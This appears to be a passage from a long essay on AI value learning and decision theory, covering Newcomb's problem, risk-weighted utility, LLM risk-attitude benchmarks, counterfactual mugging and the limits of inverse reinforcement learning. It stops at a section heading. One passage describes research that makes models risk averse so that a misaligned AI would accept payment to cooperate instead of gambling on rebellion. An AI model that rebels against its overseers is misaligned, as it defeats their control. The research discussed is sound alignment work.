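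A fixed bonus is different, and some people may have one, for example because they find it undignified to grab the last $1,000. Their behaviour would show it. If the predictor tossed a coin, an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes, while a causal decision theorist with a bonus of $1,001 for leaving the clear box would still leave it. If the predictor were 90% accurate and the clear box held $500,000, the evidential decision theorist would leave the clear box, but the causal decision theorist would take it despite the bonus. Therefore, if an AI saw an evidential decision theorist one-box once and concluded that she liked leaving clear boxes, it could choose wrongly for her in both cases.

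### What may count as an outcome

The bonus relies on treating a million dollars received while leaving the clear box behind as a different outcome from a million dollars received in some other way. The philosopher James Dreier described a general recipe for this in ethics, which is to count whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as important among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The same recipe can turn any rule for choosing into a set of utilities by ranking outcomes in which the agent followed the rule above all others. An AI with these utilities would follow the rule, but only because someone had already worked out what the rule recommends.

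The philosopher John Broome showed why this freedom is a problem for decision theory. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which standard decision theory forbids. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. If people may split outcomes whenever they like, no pattern of choices is irrational. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

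By this test, the person who finds it undignified to grab the last $1,000 can probably count leaving it as part of the outcome. The evidential decision theorist has no such reason, since she leaves the $1,000 only because doing so is a sign that the opaque box is full. Applying Broome's test also requires a view about which preferences are rational, so anyone who uses it to write down a utility function has already adopted part of a theory of rationality.

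Richard Jeffrey's decision theory treats acts, events and outcomes alike as propositions, any of which an agent can prefer to be true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. In Newcomb's problem, the desirabilities of "I take only the opaque box" and "I take both" are the expected utilities that evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the two acts. A utility function of this kind therefore seems to contain a rule for choosing, which is to make the most desirable proposition true.

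But the numbers for acts are averages weighted by conditional probabilities, and a causal decision theorist objects to choosing by those averages. She can accept both numbers as measures of how welcome the news of each act would be. She still takes both boxes, because she doesn't think people should choose acts for their value as news. She and the evidential decision theorist would then agree on the utilities of acts as well as outcomes, but still disagree about which act to choose.

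Christiano's U′ also assigns values to acts. If "values" includes people's judgements about what to do, one could say that an AI that estimated U′ accurately had learned their values. But the people whose reflection defines U′ would still have had to choose between causal and evidential reasoning, and they could not have made that choice just by knowing how much they value a million dollars.

### Attitudes to risk

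People can share utilities and credences and choose differently even without a predictor. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. They can book a table at a mediocre restaurant or try a fashionable one that takes no reservations. Both value a meal at the fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. If the meals are worth 2.4 and 1, and missing dinner is worth nothing, trying the fashionable restaurant has an expected utility of 1.2 and booking has a utility of 1, so Nate's choice maximizes expected utility.

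The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory on which Kate can be just as rational. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement on it. It weights each improvement by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble that yields y with probability p and otherwise something worse, x, the formula is:

REU = u(x) + r(p) × (u(y) − u(x))

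If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value, and the fashionable restaurant is worth 0.6 to Kate, less than the certain meal. An agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble as if it would play twice and always receive the worse result.

Economists traditionally explain caution by the shape of the utility function instead. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, a sure $50 is better than a coin toss for $100, even for someone who maximises expected utility. The two explanations can agree about one gamble and disagree about the next:

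| Gamble | Linear utility, r(p) = p² | Square-root utility, ordinary expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $25 | $25 |
| Even chance of $100 or $36 | $52 | $64 |

In the second gamble, the risk-weighted agent counts on $36 and adds a quarter of the remaining $64, which gives $52. The other agent averages the square roots, 10 and 6, to get 8, which is the utility of $64. Suppose an AI knows only that its user values the first gamble at $25, and assumes she maximises expected utility. It could infer a square-root utility function and later choose the second gamble for her over a sure $60, even though the gamble might be worth only $52 to her.

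Even with more data, the AI could not find a utility function over money that matched all of the risk-weighted agent's choices. Square-root utility is nearly linear over small changes in wealth, so someone with that utility function and $1,000 values a coin toss for one more dollar at almost exactly 50 cents. The agent with r(p) = p² values it at 25 cents, whether she starts with $1,000 or nothing.

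Her caution could instead be counted as part of the outcomes, as a dislike of being exposed to risk. But an expected utility maximiser with linear utility would need a penalty of (p − p²) × (y − x) to value gambles as she does, which is $25 for the first gamble and $16 for the second. Like the bonus for one-boxing, the penalty has to be calculated from the decision rule it was meant to replace.

Many people's choices do not fit expected utility theory if utilities are assigned only to sums of money. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, the person is choosing whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million,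 so an expected utility maximiser must choose the same way both times. An agent who combines square-root utility with r(p) = p² makes the same choices as most people. With money counted in millions, the certain $1 million is worth 1 to her and the first gamble 0.992, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.012.

Defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing on a long shot, because it brings regret. Broome's test would allow this distinction if the regret is reasonable. So some of what looks like a special rule for risk may be an ordinary value. The reply is weaker for someone who has the same preferences but expects to feel no regret.

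### Whether an AI should learn a person's attitude to risk

Buchak regards an attitude to risk as a strategy for getting what one values. A cautious person thinks securing something moderately good serves her aims better than a chance of something excellent. Others think people care about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a financial adviser who secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost nothing she values if caution is only her strategy for getting money, but if she cares about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has deprived her of something even though the bet paid off.

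An AI built for the first kind of client could use its own strategy if that got her better results, while an AI for the second kind should take only the risks she would take herself. It might be hard to defer to either client. Someone who insists on safe investments every year may end up with too little to retire on, which she would also consider a risk. The AI would have to choose between her preference for safe investments and her wish to avoid running short in retirement.

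Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to record attitudes to risk separately from utilities. They compare Kate with Tate, who does not mind risk but dislikes the food at the fashionable restaurant. If a single number sums up how each of them feels about going there, the two can look identical. But if the restaurant began to take reservations, Kate would book a table and Tate would still stay away. An AI that had learned only the combined number would not predict this difference.

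Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that designers should commit an AI to any one theory of risk. In experiments by Holt and Laury, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, so an AI that always maximised expected money would suit few of them. Rival theories each fit some people but not others, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues would rather have a system learn each user's attitude to risk than assume one. They warn that choices between hypothetical lotteries are poor evidence of that attitude, because the results depend heavily on the stakes and on how the experimenter asks. People's general descriptions of how much risk they take are more reliable, though too coarse to supply an exact function r. They therefore see considerable advantages in offering users a menu of AI agents with preset attitudes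 to risk, which would also let developers exclude reckless agents.

Here value learning can supply part of a decision theory, though only roughly. It doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, because r operates on probabilities the agent already has, and CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities the agent should use.

Language models may also come with an attitude to risk that their users did not choose. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk neutral because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose by it. As evidence, they report that earlier models were closer to risk neutral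 when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

Such a model may apply its own rule whoever it is choosing for. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers when it chose for itself, for another AI and for a person, although people are usually risk averse. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious for a person, with an indifference point of 7.98 tokens compared with 9.10 for itself. Kimi K3's indifference point was 7.76 for a person and 9.60 for itself. Both models seem to adjust to people's typical preferences, though they had no information about a particular person. Even GPT-5.6 Sol did not always maximise expected value. With dollars instead of tokens, it was risk neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average but gave up about 8% of the expected value when the gamble was worth $10 million on average.

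Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate attitudes to risk from diminishing utility, and gambles at even odds are badly suited to doing so. GPT-4.1's figure fits linear utility with r(½) = 0.38, but it fits ordinary expectation with a utility of tokens to the power 0.71 just as well. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) addresses a different problem, separating attitudes to risk from beliefs about it. Six models and 100 people reported how risky each situation was before making decisions about navigation, medical triage and investment. If a model takes the safe route because it overestimates the danger, its belief is mistaken, and correcting its attitude to risk would not fix that.

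Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, put risk aversion into a model's utilities on purpose. They hope that a misaligned AI with steeply diminishing utility for resources would accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of gambling on a rebellion. They wrote descriptions of a character who values a gain of x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

and trained four open models to behave as if they always had this description in view. The character values a coin toss for $100 at about $38, so it would take a sure $40 instead. Training made the models considerably more risk averse, especially the two from Google's Gemma family.

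Some versions described the character and its values, and others described procedures, such as how to begin whenever a decision involves its resources. The descriptions of character worked better in all four models. Both kinds specified the same utility function, so the comparison tests how best to word the lesson. It doesn't show whether the models learned a new value or a new rule.

The training also appeared to affect the models' views on Newcomb-like problems, which it did not target. Agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with CDT rose in three. Dhoot and colleagues think this shift suits a risk-averse AI, because evidential reasoning can undermine caution in an agent with many copies. Suppose an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² has to choose between $40 and a coin toss for $100. Alone, she values the toss at $25 and declines. Now suppose she is one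 of 100 copies who always choose alike, each with a separate coin to toss, and she cares about their total winnings. If they all gamble, the total will probably be close to $5,000, and she values the 100 tosses together at about $4,700. Under EDT she should gamble, because the copies would get only $4,000 if they all declined. If she followed CDT and expected the other copies to decline, she would decline too.

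Under the utility function that Dhoot and colleagues chose, however, the values of independent gambles add up, so 100 tosses are worth about $3,800 and the copies should take the sure money whether they reason causally or evidentially. An AI with that utility function would not need CDT to stay cautious. But an AI with Buchak's kind of caution could become reckless or stay cautious depending on how it reasons about its copies, so knowing a person's attitude to risk would not be enough to predict what the AI would do for her.

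### Counterfactual mugging

Updateless decision theory raises the question of whether people value what happens in situations that their evidence has ruled out. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and tells you how it landed. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. You now know that you will not receive the $10,000, and both CDT and EDT advise you to keep your money. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

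½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays.

The separation argument also applies to updatelessness, because someone who pays and someone who refuses can value dollars equally and agree that the coin was fair. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai suggested a way to bring this disagreement into values. He considers what the weights in an expected utility calculation might mean before an agent has observed anything. They could be beliefs about which possible world is real, or measures of how real each world is. If all possible worlds are real, the weights could be beliefs about which one the agent is in, or they could express how much the agent cares about each.

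Dai leans towards the last reading because every set of starting weights looks arbitrary. For example, one popular method gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. It is hard to justify choosing one language over another if the weights represent beliefs held in complete ignorance. Someone whose weights represent how much she cares about each world may not need a justification, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

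On this reading, seeing tails tells an agent which world she is in, but it gives her no reason to care less about the world where the coin landed heads. Suppose she gives that world a share c of her concern and the tails world the rest. If her decision counts in both worlds, paying is worth it when

c × $10,000 > (1 − c) × $100

which is to say when c is above about 1%. Someone who refuses may care almost entirely about the world she can see around her. She and the person who pays would then have different values, and neither would have to be making a mistake about how to choose.

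Whether her decision counts in both worlds still depends on the decision theory. A causal decision theorist who cared equally about both worlds could point out that handing over $100 on tails does not cause the predictor to pay on heads. She would refuse unless she also judged whole policies instead of single acts. An evidential decision theorist with the same concerns would treat paying as evidence that the predictor pays on heads. Caring about the other world can replace the refusal to update, but it doesn't settle how an act in one world bears on results in the other.

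Several people objected to Dai's suggestion in the comments. One worried that it would make the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist a matter of taste. The reply was that reason plays no part in choosing the initial weights, any more than in choosing a utility function, but that someone who has chosen them can still draw the wrong conclusions from them. Another reader asked why he should care about simple worlds when he could care about worlds in which everything goes his way. A commenter asked whether he would really put all his money into lottery tickets if he learned that all possible worlds exist, and suggested that if not, he might already care more about simple worlds. The reader answered that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which seemed to be evidence about the kind of world he lives in. But he can learn from that failure only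 if the past is a guide to the future, and that assumption also has to come from the initial weights.

The caring reading also seems to give the wrong reason for ordinary beliefs. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi admits that he would not treat someone's 50% credence that Bigfoot is in the next room like a preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream. He recommends thinking of probabilities as betting odds instead. One reader replied that how likely something is differs from how one should bet on it, and another replied that people bet as they do because they expect better consequences. The same objections apply to caring. Someone who refuses to bet on Bigfoot would normally explain that he isn't there, and it would be odd for her to say instead that she cares little about the worlds where he is.

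The alternative, an objective measure over possible worlds, also has difficulties. *PSA*, a post on LessWrong, describes a debate of about two decades between defenders of such a measure and people who, like Dai, see the measure as an expression of preference. If the objective measure favours simplicity, it seems to imply that people matter more when they are easier to locate in the universe. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to implement it.

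Dai's suggestion mostly moves the difficulty for value learning into the problem of working out what people value. He concedes that this adds another hard problem to those already counted as problems about values, and that it may never be solved there. An AI would have to learn how much people care about worlds that they know are not their own. Their everyday behaviour would reveal little about this, because what they do in one world rarely affects what happens in another, so someone who cares about both acts just like someone who updates on her evidence. Designers also could not rely on evidence to correct a poor starting point, as Bostrom hoped it would correct an AI's prior probabilities. Evidence can change what an AI expects to see next, but it would not give the AI a reason to care more or less about a world it had ruled out.

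### Whether values can be handed over separately

Even if values and rules for choosing are different, it may be impossible to pass on one without the other. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, makes a similar point about values and credences. Many philosophers of science propose that scientists should disclose the value judgements behind their work, or take such judgements from the public. These proposals assume that one could list a person's values and give the list to someone else. Winsberg thinks this is impossible in practice. His example is a pedestrian who asks an expert whether she can cross the road before a truck arrives. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the harm of being hit against the benefit of getting across. The expert may be unable to say afterwards how much each consideration contributed.

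Winsberg identifies values with the utilities of decision theory and, following Jeffrey, thinks the relevant outcomes are very specific. Wrongly declaring a belt buckle sound could lead to fallen trousers in a classroom or a fatal fall on a mountain, so no single number describes how bad the mistake is. A complete list of utilities would have to cover all the later consequences. Even that list wouldn't contain a decision theory, because two experts could agree on every utility in it and still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

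His account of what utilities are poses a more serious challenge to the separation argument. He holds that utilities are what a theorist has to posit to understand someone's choices as rational, and that they need not be states of mind people consult when they decide. The theorist therefore needs a standard of rational choice before she can say what anyone's utilities are. Someone who pays up to $25 for a 50% chance of $100 has square-root utility by the standard of ordinary expectation and linear utility by the standard of r(p) = p². On this account, asking which utilities she has makes no sense until we settle on a standard, so the second premise of the separation argument becomes doubtful for theories of risk. The premise survives for CDT and EDT, because someone who has settled on a theory of risk can still measure utilities with coin bets, about which the two theories agree.

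Winsberg claims that people can hardly ever separate their values from their credences in practice, not that the two are the same thing. He and Stephanie Harvard suggest that scientists whose models affect policy involve the people concerned directly in choices about method, instead of asking them for a list of values. An AI could likewise consult people about particular decisions as they come up. If it asked the pedestrian whether to cross, her answer would already combine her estimate of the truck's speed, her fear of injury and her way of weighing a small chance of disaster. But to advise her about a different road, the AI would have to work out how much each had contributed.

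## Whether a learner can tell values from decision procedure by watching behaviour

An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour must assume something about how they act on those values. If it assumes the wrong decision theory, it can badly misjudge what a person values, even from a choice as simple as which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

### The one-boxer who seems to dislike money

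A forum post, *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, describes a learner that watches people face Newcomb's problem. The learner keeps only the reward functions on which the person's act beats the alternatives. When someone takes only the opaque box, the learner calculates that she gave up $1,000 whatever that box held, because the predictor had already filled the boxes. It concludes that she prefers less money. The learner assumed causal decision theory, without being told to, when it compared her two acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed.

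The post then adds the option of doing nothing. Someone who disliked money would walk away rather than risk receiving a million dollars, so the learner can now tell that the one-boxer doesn't dislike money. It still can't conclude that she wants as much money as possible, because it expects such a person to take both boxes. It has to explain her choice by some other preference, such as liking to leave clear boxes behind.

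A learner that assumed EDT would make the opposite mistake. Under EDT, two-boxing forgoes most of the expected winnings, so a causal decision theorist who took both boxes would seem to prefer less money.

### Choices that separate the explanations

A better learner would treat the decision theory as something to find out. Suppose it considers three explanations of why someone took one box from a predictor that is right 90% of the time. She may use CDT and dislike money. She may use EDT and like money. Or she may use CDT, like money, and value leaving the clear box behind at $1,001. The explanations differ in what they predict about other choices:

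| | Offered a free $10 | Predictor right 50% of the time | Predictor right 90% of the time, $2,000 in the clear box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, dislikes money | declines | one box | one box |
| EDT, likes money | accepts | both boxes | one box |
| CDT, likes money and leaving the clear box | accepts | one box | both boxes |

If she picks up a $10 note from the pavement, the learner can rule out that she dislikes money. Everyday choices like this can't distinguish between the other two explanations, so the learner has to vary the predictor's accuracy or the sum in the clear box.

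Other explanations would fit the results of all these tests. A causal decision theorist whose bonus for leaving the clear box rose and fell with the predictor's accuracy would choose exactly as EDT recommends. So would one who mistakenly believed that her choice could change what was in the opaque box. The learner might reject the variable bonus as too contrived to be a human value, but people do hold mistaken beliefs about causes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a general problem, because behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world. To tell EDT from functional decision theory, the learner would also need to see the person choose when both boxes are transparent.

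People also make mistakes, so most learners allow for some randomness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c depends on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

A larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose that when two sums differ by $1,000, someone picks the larger one 99% of the time. If she used CDT, she would one-box only 1% of the time, because under CDT one-boxing forgoes $1,000. If she used EDT, she would one-box almost always, because under EDT one-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing. A learner that began 99% confident in CDT would be only about 50% confident after seeing her one-box once. But if the learner had never considered EDT, it would treat that choice as a mistake, and after ten in a row it would have to conclude that she preferred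 less money.

### Repairs that assume a decision theory

The forum post describes several ways to repair the learner. One is to have it take into account that one-boxers make more money in the long run. But the learner is trying to explain a single choice, which the person made after the predictor had filled the boxes. If it credits that choice with the long-run winnings of one-boxers, it has already assumed that she doesn't reason as CDT recommends. Another repair is to have the learner simulate a decision to become the type of person who one-boxes. According to the post, this amounts to assuming functional decision theory, which would make the learner misread people who use CDT.

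The learner could instead infer the decision theory along with the reward. The post calls this a hard problem in its own right. Part of the difficulty appears in the comparison of boxes above, where the learner needed a list of candidate theories and separate evidence that the person liked money.

The learner could also restrict itself to simple choices, on which all the decision theories agree. According to the post, such choices probably don't reveal everything people care about. They would also reveal nothing about which decision theory a person uses. And a choice that looks simple may not be simple to the person making it. For example, someone might vote because she regards her own vote as evidence that thousands of like-minded people will vote too. A learner that considered only what her vote causes might wrongly conclude that she enjoys voting for its own sake.

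If Newcomb-like choices are rare, the learner could average over so many situations that these choices hardly affect the values it infers. One commenter asked whether anyone knew how rare they are. Even if they are very rare, this method treats one-boxing as noise, so an AI that relied on it would have no reason to one-box on anyone's behalf.

The post also notes that the learner's presence can change the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Suppose a one-boxer knows that a powerful AI is inferring her values and will later allocate resources based on them. If being understood is worth more to her than the million dollars, then under functional decision theory she should take both boxes, so that the AI learns she likes money. The post raises the concern that an AI of this kind could make people less cooperative with one another.

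Another commenter replied that the difficulty does not depend on Newcomb's problem, because any learner with a bad model of how people choose will infer the wrong values. For instance, people routinely underestimate how long their work will take, and a learner that didn't account for this might infer that they enjoy missing deadlines.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. It covers her decision theory along with her biases and other limitations. A planner and a reward function fit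 her behaviour if

p(R) = π

To give the learner the best possible chance, Mindermann and Armstrong assume that it already knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything she would do. They then prove the following theorem:

*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

The proof uses a planner p that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives, so observing π doesn't reveal the reward function. For example, someone who has never eaten gravel could want to eat it more than anything else, if her choices don't depend on what she wants.

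The consequences for an AI acting on her behalf could be severe. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best possible policy. Building on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers. Two reward functions that make the same acts optimal in one environment may make different acts optimal in another, so a learner can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity about the planner, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows everything the person would do.

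### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

A planner that ignores rewards seems like a cheat, and a scientist would normally reject such an explanation in favour of a simpler or more natural one. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore ask whether a learner could find the right pair by preferring simple ones. They measure the complexity of a pair, K(p, R), by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

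- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero for everything. The person wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for each action in π and 0 for all others. The person wants to do exactly what she does.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for each action in π and 0 for all others. The person hates everything she does and always does what she hates most.

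These explanations are useless, but they are about as simple as any that fit. To see why, take any pair (p, R) that fits the person's behaviour. Applying p to R produces π, and a short fixed recipe turns π into any of the three degenerate pairs. Anyone with a program for (p, R) can therefore write a program for, say, the zero-reward pair by adding a few lines. If those lines have length c, and p_π is the planner that always returns π, then

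K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest one, so the zero-reward pair is within c of the minimum.

A similar argument reverses both the planner and the reward function in the explanation the learner is looking for. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would have done. Given the reward function −R, it returns π, and the two minus signs hardly lengthen the program. For the one-boxer who uses EDT and likes money, an equally good explanation is that she dislikes money and always chooses the act that EDT ranks lowest. This explanation also predicts that she will pick up the $10 note, so the learner can't rule it out the way it ruled out CDT with a dislike of money.

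The argument depends on the programming language. A language could be built in which a single symbol stands for the intended pair, so Mindermann and Armstrong have to assume a language in which their recipes are short. They find that the problem remains when they count a program's running time as well as its length.

They argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of human bias would contain many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's choices between gambles, participants gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. But even if the intended pair were very simple, its negative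 would be about equally simple, so a learner still could not use simplicity to choose between them.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. People can judge one another's motives and often agree, so they presumably share some assumptions of this kind. Other researchers have tried to find out how much a learner has to assume.

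### Learning people's biases

One approach is to give the learner a list of likely biases. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds this impatience into a learner's model of people, so that the learner can infer their biases and preferences together. A learner could handle decision theories in the same way, with CDT, EDT and their rivals as the candidates. The method relies on the right candidate being on the list.

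In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases without starting from a list of them. They simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave in to temptation on the way to a larger reward. A neural network learned to imitate an agent's planner, and the learner then used it to infer the agent's rewards from its behaviour.

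Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. In one version of their method, the learner also knew the agent's rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other it knew none of them, but it started from a network that imitated an optimal agent, on the assumption that the real agents were not far from optimal. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum reward an AI could collect by pursuing the rewards that each method inferred:

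| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with some outside information about what the agents wanted or how well they pursued it. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For an optimal agent, the learner achieved 98.1% with an exact model of the agent and 86.9% when it learned the planner from known rewards. Shah and colleagues judged that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the gain from flexibility.

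The grids contained no predictors, so the experiment could not have separated CDT from EDT. Known rewards might still help to separate them. If a person's other choices show how much she values money, her choices in Newcomb's problem become evidence about her planner. The learner would then have to assume that she reasons the same way elsewhere. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different habits for different kinds of task. Someone might take one box but defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a colleague who thinks just as she does.

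### Decisions under uncertainty

Ordinary choices can reveal more about people's values when the right answer is unclear. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study inverse decision theory, in which a learner watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and infers how bad she considers each kind of mistake. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the cost of missing a heart attack. If a patient has probability q of having a heart attack, the expected costs are:

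- Treating: c × (1 − q)
- Not treating: (1 − c) × q

The doctor treats a patient when q is at least c. A learner that knows q for each patient can find c by seeing the value of q at which she starts to treat. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's theorem implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, unless c is very close to 0 or 1. If every case is clear-cut, q is always 0 or 1, and the learner can't find c however many decisions it sees.

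The method can still work when the decision-maker is irrational in some ways. For example, a hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows this, it can find c about as easily as before. If it doesn't know which information she is ignoring, it can still find c under further technical conditions, but it needs to see more decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor minimises expected cost. Suppose instead that she is cautious in Buchak's sense, with the risk function r(p) = p², and regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment. She would start to treat at a probability of about 13% instead of 20%, and the learner would conclude that she regards a missed heart attack as more than six times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the right answer for each patient is fixed before the doctor decides. Her decision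 neither causes a heart attack nor adds to her evidence about one, so CDT and EDT recommend the same choice.

A learner could look for a similar threshold in Newcomb's problem by varying the predictor's accuracy. With $200,000 in the clear box and a possible $1 million in the opaque one, an evidential decision theorist switches to one-boxing when accuracy passes 60%, and a causal decision theorist never switches. Someone who gave each theory half her credence and averaged their verdicts, as MacAskill recommends, would switch at 70%. But so would an evidential decision theorist who valued the million only two and a half times as much as the $200,000. The learner could tell these two people apart by watching them bet on coin flips, which would show how much each valued the million.

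Some mistakes also reveal what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better. The learner can infer her preference from this only if it knows she is an optimist.

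### Small errors about how people choose

A learner can infer badly wrong values even if its model of how people choose is roughly correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine this problem for the most common models, including optimal choice and Boltzmann rationality. They call a model misspecified if people don't choose as it describes, and they doubt that anyone could avoid misspecification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

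In Newcomb's problem, for example, a learner that assumes CDT can get an evidential decision theorist's attitude to money backwards, even though CDT correctly predicts nearly everything she does in ordinary life. Skalse and Abate's result concerns the worst case, however, and typical errors may be smaller. They cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found large errors when a learner had the wrong model of people but smaller ones as the model improved.

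Even a perfect model of how people choose leaves some ambiguity about rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a precise account of it for one standard model. Give each situation s any number Φ(s), and let s′ be the situation that follows and γ the factor by which the person discounts the future. Replacing the reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, and no amount of data reveals which Φ is correct. What she gains from the extra terms at one step she loses at the next. If the environment changes, however, the terms may no longer cancel, and an AI that had learned the altered reward could choose badly. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner can sometimes avoid this by watching people in environments that differ enough from one another. It can then choose well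 in new environments without having identified the reward exactly. But guarantees of this kind start from a correct model of how people choose.

When that model is wrong, the learner may get no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the calculation still yields a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the learner has left out. For example, a commuter who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed will seem to dislike crossing it. Similarly, a learner that leaves out a person's decision theory may mistake part of it for a desire.

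People can also change how they choose while a learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human mistakes assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. Someone might take both boxes on Monday, read about EDT during the week and take one box on Friday. A learner that assumed her way of choosing was fixed would have to attribute the difference to a change in her values.

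### Inferring values from other values

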